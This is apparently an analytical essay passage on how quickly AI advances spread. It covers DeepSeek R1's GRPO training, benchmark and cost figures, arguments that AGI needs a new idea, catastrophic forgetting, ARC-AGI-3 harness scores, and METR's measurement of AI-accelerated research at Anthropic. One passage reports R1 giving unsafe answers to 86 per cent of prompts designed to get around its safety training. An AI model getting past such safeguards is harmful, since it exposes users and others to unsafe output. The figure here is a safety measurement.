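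The next step was to compare each answer with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and there are $G$ answers, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose there are four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The first answer's advantage is $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = 1$, and the four advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training then makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely.

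If only the first answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about 1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four had been wrong, none would have scored above the average and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

To turn these advantages into a change in the model, DeepSeek adjusted the parameters to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

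$\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model would write answer $i$, divided by the probability before the update. Raising $\rho_i$ for a good answer increases $J$, but the clip removes any benefit from raising it above $1+\varepsilon$, which limits how much a single update changes the model. $D_i$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

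DeepSeek researchers had introduced this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in an earlier paper. The usual alternative, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well a half-written answer will turn out. That prediction is hard when the model may later revise its reasoning. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO probably wasn't what made the reasoning possible, though it saved memory and tuning effort.

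Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. However, its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, cleaned up with human help, so that it would write more readably. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. From the resulting model it collected about 600,000 examples of correct reasoning, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained V3-Base on both. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. These stages barely changed the AIME score, but they raised R1's coding-contest rating from 1,444 to 2,029 and its score for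 following instructions from 47 to 83 per cent.

### Scores and costs

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) compares R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from official reports. The test conditions may therefore differ slightly. Scores are percentages except for Codeforces, which is a rating.

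| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (coding contests) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding problems) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
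| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was level with o1 in maths and close to it in most coding tests, but well behind in factual knowledge and code editing. V3's training text may have included reworded versions of some older exam questions. That can't explain much of the result, because on the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1 was trained, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.

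The low cost attracted as much attention as the scores. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips for V3, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *Nature* supplement adds 147,000 hours, or $294,000, for R1: 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training data and 41,000 for R1 itself. Headlines that put R1's cost at $300,000 left out V3, which accounts for 95 per cent of the $5.87 million total.

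Even the total covers only chip time for the listed training stages. It leaves out salaries, the cost of data, earlier research and failed experiments. The R1 figure also excludes DeepSeek's pilot runs on older A100 chips, which used a model of about 30 billion parameters.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted DeepSeek's numbers, and it gives 30.84 million hours, on better chips, for Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B. But *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently calculates that a model with V3's design and training data would need about 2.5 million hours, so DeepSeek's stated chip time is plausible. The R1 stage doesn't look unusually cheap either, since *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $530,000 for the same stage of MiniMax-M1, a later Chinese model. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training cost, so nobody outside the company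 can say how much less DeepSeek spent to match it.

### Why it took only four months

One explanation is that the idea was simple and many people were already pursuing it. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes how many leading laboratories had long aimed to combine language models with the reinforcement learning behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Others also succeeded at about the same time as DeepSeek. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released in late 2024, scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, slightly above o1-preview, but was far behind it on graduate science. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its report on the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. Later papers such as *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) and *RLVE* (2025) cite many similar projects, including DeepScaleR, whose title claims that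 a model of only 1.5 billion parameters surpassed o1-preview.

These results are weaker evidence of independent discovery than they look, because all of these teams published after o1-preview appeared. Knowing that the method worked was valuable. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeatedly failed to improve on AIME. A team that had never heard of o1 might reasonably have stopped there, but DeepSeek moved to larger models and found the gains.

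DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024, only 69 days after o1-preview came out, and claimed that it matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH. A forum post that day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, described the model as weaker on other tasks, but its author had previously thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

OpenAI sold o1 and advertised its results, which showed rivals that the method worked. A laboratory that used such a model only for its own research would reveal much less to them, and its lead might last considerably longer.

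DeepSeek's speed also owes much to the base model it already had, V3-Base. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that a model already produces some of the time, and a better base model produces more of them. When DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model over 10,000 steps of similar training, that model reached 47 per cent on AIME 2024, against R1-Zero's 78. Training R1-Zero from V3-Base took only about eight days on 512 chips. DeepSeek would have wanted a model like V3 whether or not o1 existed, so most of the work needed to match o1 was already under way.

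The most contentious explanation is that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* recounts media reports that OpenAI researchers suspected this. DeepSeek told the R1 paper's referees that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's web data contained many answers written by those models, which may have passed on some of their knowledge. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check the denial directly.

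But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so rivals had little of it to copy, and DeepSeek's method also worked on a base model older than o1. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, and the resulting model scored 22 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 8 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, thought other laboratories' replications also suggested that the recipe didn't need OpenAI's examples. OpenAI's outputs may have made V3 somewhat better, but they probably don't explain the jump from V3 to R1.

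The base model and OpenAI's public demonstration seem to be the most important reasons DeepSeek matched o1 so quickly. The method was simple enough to copy easily once people knew what to look for, but researchers had wanted something like it for years without producing a model like o1.

### How complete the match was

R1-Zero scored about twice as high as V3 on AIME, though its training used only about 4 per cent as much chip time. The gains were uneven. R1 improved on V3 by 41 percentage points on AIME but by only 7 on software repairs, partly because those tests take a long time to run and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on them. Guo and colleagues expected the method to work wherever a program can reliably check the result, and considered tasks such as writing an open problem. The tasks that a program can reliably check are wide-ranging, but the definition of AGI covers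 more.

How long OpenAI kept the advance to itself depends on whether the count starts at o1-preview's release or at OpenAI's earlier private work. A rival claimed the same level in maths 69 days after the release, and R1 came out after 130 days. But OpenAI had o1's first results before September. Press reports had already described a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, and in November 2023 other reports said that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a breakthrough. If that was the same line of work, OpenAI's private lead over R1 was at least fourteen months.

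R1 also matched a model that OpenAI had already released, and by then OpenAI had developed newer ones. When OpenAI (2024) launched o1-preview, it also published evaluations of the next update. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article about R1's release, mentions o3, a successor to o1 that was not yet widely available. The 130 days therefore measure how long OpenAI's product stayed ahead, but they are weak evidence of the gap between the two companies' best internal models. That internal gap matters more for Kokotajlo's argument about decisive leads.

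Copying o1 required a base model that took millions of dollars of chip time to train, a cluster of about 2,000 advanced chips and a team that already knew how to use them. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was bans on chip shipments, never money. Once R1 was out, others needed far less, because they could download it and its licence let them train their own models on its outputs. DeepSeek itself trained the 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on R1's answers, and it scored 73 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning on it instead.

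R1 matched o1 less closely as a product. It could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and it was much easier to misuse. In DeepSeek's tests with prompts designed to get around safety training, R1 gave unsafe responses 86 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for o1. DeepSeek's filters cut R1's rate to 4 per cent, but people who downloaded the model had to supply their own.

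R1 gave DeepSeek a worldwide reputation, and by September 2025 people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that R1 might have influenced almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 up to that point. Commercial users seem to have gained much less than researchers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike the open models of 2026. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1's weaknesses with tools and software make the general point believable. DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's scores and published its method, but R1 still couldn't do most of the paid work that reasoning models would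 later do.

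## Laboratories and researchers who think an idea is still missing

OpenAI and DeepSeek made their reasoning models from parts that researchers had known about for years. Several prominent researchers think AGI will also take an idea that nobody has found yet, or at least not published. People often cite them in support of the breakthrough view, but a missing idea alone would not make that view correct. If someone sees a 70 per cent chance that AGI needs a new idea, a 50 per cent chance that one would then be enough, and a 40 per cent chance that a leading Western laboratory would then find it and keep it to itself, the chance of all three is 14 per cent.

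### Who believes what

Ilya Sutskever comes closest to the full breakthrough view. He co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start a research company, Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that scaling alone would no longer transform the field and that research ideas mattered again. He thought the basic fault was that models generalise much worse than people do. He declined to describe his idea for fixing this because companies no longer discuss such things freely. But he expected rivals to produce something similar after a while, as they had with earlier advances.

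Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris, is surer than Sutskever that language models are the wrong route. He wants to replace them with systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Although he thinks an idea is missing, he expects gradual progress from many places, which is close to the ecosystem view. The system he designed in 2022 had half a dozen interacting parts, and in a 2024 interview he dismissed the notion that somebody will discover the secret of AGI and switch it on.

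Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI. He suspected that AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and has since founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. In a 2025 essay with Richard Sutton, he argued that AI must learn mainly from its own experience, since human text can't teach it what people don't know. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, thinks the field needs new ideas and that secrecy delays them. He said in 2024 that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, partly by leading other laboratories to stop publishing.

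The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been more confident in present methods. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the company knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in February 2026 that more computing, data and reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and that models might not need to keep learning after training if they could use long inputs well.

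Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, with Chollet's account of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A model that learned every common office task in training might meet OpenAI's definition even if it learned nothing new on the job. By Chollet's standard, the same model could be far from AGI, because a developer can give a model skill at known tasks by training it on enough data. Chollet and Altman could therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether an idea is missing.

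The question is open even within Google DeepMind. Genewein and colleagues think present trends could continue to the end of the decade, which would multiply effective computing power (including gains from better algorithms) by about a thousand, but that the current approach could just as well reach its natural limits by then.

The best-known survey on the question comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reported in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The wording leaves unclear whether training a model to reason, as DeepSeek trained R1, counts as a current approach or a new one. A respondent who expected ten modest improvements would also have given the same answer as one who expected a single great discovery.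 The survey therefore supports, as of early 2025, the claim that larger models alone won't be enough, but it does not support the rest of the breakthrough view.

### Why models stop learning

Researchers most often describe continual learning as the missing ability. It means acquiring new knowledge and skills after training without losing old ones. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model can use a document or correction it receives during a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights, so an assistant that has learned a company's filing system in one conversation has to read about it again in the next.

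Developers have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. One set of weights serves millions of people, and a separate version for each customer would cost more to store and run. Changes based on users' conversations could also spread private information or let malicious users teach the model bad behaviour. The developer would have to repeat its safety tests after each change.

The harder problem is that new training tends to erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Let the model's answer to inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ be

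$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Suppose the model has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. Its developer now teaches it to answer 3 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Only $w_1$ affects that answer, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The model now gives the right answer to the new question but answers 4 to the old one.

The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would have answered both questions correctly. Training did not find them because nothing in the new example showed that the old answer mattered. In a large model, billions of weights each contribute to many skills, so the same thing happens on a much larger scale. More generally, a small training step of size $\eta$ on new material changes the error on old material by about

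$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Each $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which that error rises fastest. Training on the new task also helps the old one if the two directions broadly agree, but makes the old skill worse if they conflict.

One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which in the two-weight model finds the solution that works for both. This gets expensive when the old material is most of the internet, and a company that downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't have that material. Another method, published by DeepMind researchers in 2017, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. But in the example both weights mattered equally for the old answer, so the penalty would stop $w_1$ somewhere between 1 and 3, and the model would partly forget the old answer and only partly learn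 the new one. These remedies are partial, and researchers still lack one that works cheaply for years of varied experience.

### Few examples and models of the world

Sutskever's complaint about generalisation is mostly that models need too much experience. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, whereas a child has heard very roughly 100 million words by the early teens. The model's total is more than a hundred thousand times larger, though the child also has sight, touch and whatever evolution built in. Models do learn quickly from examples in a prompt, often continuing a pattern after seeing it two or three times. They need many more examples when training has to change their weights, so an efficient method of continual learning might solve much of this problem too.

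LeCun's proposal concerns world models, which predict what will happen next, including what will follow from an action. A model that predicts video one pixel at a time has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and usually irrelevant. LeCun's approach makes the prediction in a learned representation, a list of numbers that can leave the leaves out. If $x$ is the present scene, $a$ an action and $y$ the scene that follows, training minimises

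$$L = \lVert g(f(x), a) - \bar{f}(y)\rVert^2$$

The encoder $f$ turns a scene into its representation, and the predictor $g$ estimates the next representation from the current one and the action. The function $\bar{f}$ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Without this copy or some other safeguard, the encoder could turn every scene into zeros, and the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless.

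To plan, the system encodes a picture of its goal, predicts the results of many sequences of actions and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then guide robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen in training. This is good evidence that the method works for simple physical tasks, but the definition of AGI covers a far wider range of work.

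### A test built for learning on the spot

Chollet's ARC puzzles provide the clearest test of whether present methods can handle unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, released the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Before the release, it had stated on its website that AGI was unsolved and still needed new ideas. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the objects, the rules and the goal by trying moves (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

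The score depends on how many moves a model needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{AI moves}}\right)^2\right)$$

The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many moves to complete a level scores 25 per cent, and one that needs five times as many scores 4 per cent. ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human number, so any completed level would earn at least 4 per cent. With that limit, an overall score of 0.5 per cent means that models failed to finish at least seven-eighths of the levels, counting later levels more heavily as the scoring does. The early models mostly failed to work out the games.

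The scores then rose very quickly. The intermediate scores come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Anthropic's July score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December scores come from a news article, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, on results the foundation released on 4 December. All figures are percentages.

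| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | about 0.5 | – |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

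### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and returns its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and has the model choose which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work without reconstructing it from notes.

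Astra's 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $18,800 against $26,100 for its best run on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning setting off. Keeping a good record of the game seems to matter more than thinking longer about each move. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, as many reports did, because Sol got its score on the Standard harness.

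OpenAI had already complained about this in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it tested Sol with retained reasoning and compression, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the result as 38.3 per cent, against 30.2 for Opus 5. The comparison may not be fair, because Opus 5 earned its score on the hidden games and Sol's may have come from the public practice games. Zeng and colleagues give Sol 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 on the hidden ones, and a tripling fits the public score better.

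Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, so long as ARC Prize reports them and their cost. He objected, with good reason, to harnesses designed for the benchmark. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built a special harness and zero on an unfamiliar game. The Standard score is better for comparing developers, while the adapter score is probably a better guide to what a customer can get from the model. On either score, a model that did well had learned the rules of unfamiliar games without anyone retraining its weights.

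### Did the rise need a new idea?

When it ran with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, though the median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to distinguish people from machines even after models could solve the games. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects, rules and planned moves, which was in effect a small symbolic world model of each game. These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't learn an unfamiliar task on the spot.

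Nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether a new idea produced the gain, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its training methods. More practice on similar games could explain part of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a related problem with the earlier puzzles, which it calls knowledge-dependent overfitting. But the Witness results cover only Opus 5, and Astra scored twice as high on ARC-AGI-3 six weeks later, which is a reason not to attribute the whole rise to practice.

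Tests that keep the model the same give better evidence on whether an idea is missing. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games with Schema and 13 per cent without it. The 95 per cent is self-reported, and ARC Prize has not verified it. The team also reran low-scoring games with a stronger setting and kept the better result. Even so, such a large gain with the same weights suggests that much of the ability was already in the model and a better procedure was needed to use it.

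Several other groups found much the same procedure that month. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of 99 to 100 per cent on the public games, the cheapest for $400. The systems behind these scores test written rules or programs against a record of play. This looks like progress as Hanson describes it. Astra then did something similar in its own notes, without instructions from a special harness. Step-by-step reasoning likewise began as a prompting trick and became a trained skill.

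### What the games leave out

ARC Prize called Astra a step change but did not call it AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same result.

The test also barely addresses the main question about continual learning. A model's notes last for one game, and its score doesn't depend on whether playing 99 games improves its hundredth. An employee who could master any new task in an hour but forgot it overnight would do very well on ARC-AGI-3. Such forgetting may not matter if notes and long records keep improving, which is roughly Amodei's argument, but it matters a great deal if people's skill depends on years of small changes that nobody could write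 down. The games are an even weaker test of LeCun's claim, because a rule that fits in a line of code is much easier to model than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will address what its organisers call the invention gap by setting tasks that require new ideas. Mathematics already provides some evidence that present models can produce such ideas. In late November 2026, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

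If the result holds up, it is hard to argue that models can only repeat what people have written. A sceptic can reply that Lean proofs, like R1's maths answers, are unusually easy to check. A laboratory can also check a new idea for AI by training a model and measuring its performance, but each attempt is slow and expensive. Still, anyone who thinks AGI needs one more idea should now take seriously the chance that AI will help find it. That chance is part of the reason for automating AI research.

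### How long the lead in the games lasted

The advance on ARC-AGI-3 was very large as the benchmark measures it, but the squared scoring formula exaggerates it. A model that finished every level in twice the human number of moves would score 25 per cent, and one that took about 1.26 times as many would match Astra's 62.7 per cent. Opus 5 held the record on the Standard harness for about six weeks before Astra passed it, and by December another Anthropic model was ahead. If one of these companies had found a decisive idea about learning, the other either had the same idea or caught up without it.

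Small teams also did well. The winner of ARC Prize's own ARC-AGI-3 competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6 per cent, and all the winning systems are open source and run offline. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the same team had won an interim prize in June with a small open-source language model that wrote and ran Python code. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best competition score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI without internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). These results show that a small team with a capable open model and some clever software could match a frontier laboratory's score on a narrow test of learning within a few months. But the teams designed their systems for the contest, whereas Astra is a general product, so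 the scores aren't evidence that they caught up with OpenAI.

The gains are harder to trace. OpenAI and Anthropic got publicity and perhaps better products, and Chen's team won $442,500. Other researchers got the winning code for free and can use it on problems outside ARC Prize.

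## AI that does AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own models to help build the next ones. Among the developments of 2026, this is the strongest candidate for the decisive advance that the breakthrough view expects, because models that are better at AI research could find further advances sooner, including any idea still missing for AGI. It is also the first serious trial of recursive self-improvement, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008.

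### How the loop works

Developers improve language models through a cycle of experiments. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a better filter for training text, and someone writes the code for it. They train a small model with the change, compare it with one trained without it, and repeat the test at a larger scale if the result looks good. Changes that pass these tests go into the next full training run. Today's models can help with each of these steps, especially the coding. The new model then does the same work faster or with fewer mistakes, so the next cycle should take less time.

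Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A simple model shows how these two effects compete. Let $g$ be the rate at which algorithms improve, as a percentage a year:

$$g = k\,\frac{L^{a}K^{1-a}}{A^{b}}$$

$L$ is research labour from people or AI, $K$ is the compute available for experiments, and $A$ is how good the algorithms already are. The exponent $a$ sets how much labour matters compared with experiments, $b$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $k$ is a constant.

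Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling $A$ doubles the research labour a company can get from the same chips. If the company has no more compute for experiments, the pace of progress, $g$, is proportional to $A^{a-b}$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, every doubling of $A$ raises the pace by 15 per cent, so progress keeps accelerating. With $b = 0.8$ instead, every doubling lowers the pace by 19 per cent, so progress gradually slows. This is the equation $dy/dt = my^p$ from the 2008 debate with $p = 1 + a - b$, and progress accelerates only if $a$ is greater than $b$. A company whose $a$ is less than $b$ can still speed up by buying more compute, for as long as its money lasts.

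Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Their July 2026 piece is listed in the *Notes* of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. The answer depends heavily on compute. In the extreme model mentioned in connection with the transformer, progress could not grow faster than the supply of chips for long. If AI researchers can learn more from each experiment, compute matters less and the feedback is more likely to sustain itself. Nobody knows $a$ or $b$ precisely enough to settle the question.

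Even a self-sustaining loop of AI research would not widen a lead if every developer had one. To widen its lead through automation, the leader must gain a lot from it, avoid running short of compute for experiments soon after it begins, and keep its tools and methods from rivals long enough to use them.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of the gains comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied data from Anthropic that outsiders rarely see: test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and records of spending on running AI agents. The team also held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving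 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number, much as Ho and colleagues did. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025, and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

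The result depends a good deal on which models METR counts. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three by codename, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and kept its old pace before and after. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit that pattern.

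Other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, so an error in the earlier rate matters as much as an error in the recent one. For example, if a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, its progress has accelerated 1.9 times. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the acceleration is only 1.4 times.

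METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* are tasks that a program or a language model can grade. They add that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. AGI would have to do plenty of messy work, so a doubled rate of improvement on the index does not mean that progress toward AGI is also twice as fast.

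### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

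There are some reasons to trust that judgement. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for one. METR also published its objections to the redactions, even though it noted that such criticism could cost it future access to companies. But outsiders can check little beyond the index scores, and the people who saw the rest disagreed about what it meant.

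Anthropic's own statements broadly agree with METR's estimate. A few days before METR published, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. The amended filing, as quoted in the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, disclosed that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's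 early warning threshold.

A company about to sell shares may want its technology to sound impressive, but it can also get into legal trouble for leaving out a risk. Either way, the filing, the risk report and METR's assessment all draw on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

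METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the present speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this figure very uncertain. Taken literally, these estimates imply that Anthropic is now moving at 1.9 times its old pace and would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace without AI.

METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. The switch to reasoning models may be one of them. Epoch AI found that two straight lines best fit progress since 2023 on three of four measures, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for ordinary models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, six months before o1-preview, so it mixes both kinds of model. That could make a later period of reasoning models look like an acceleration, even if AI had done none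 of the research.

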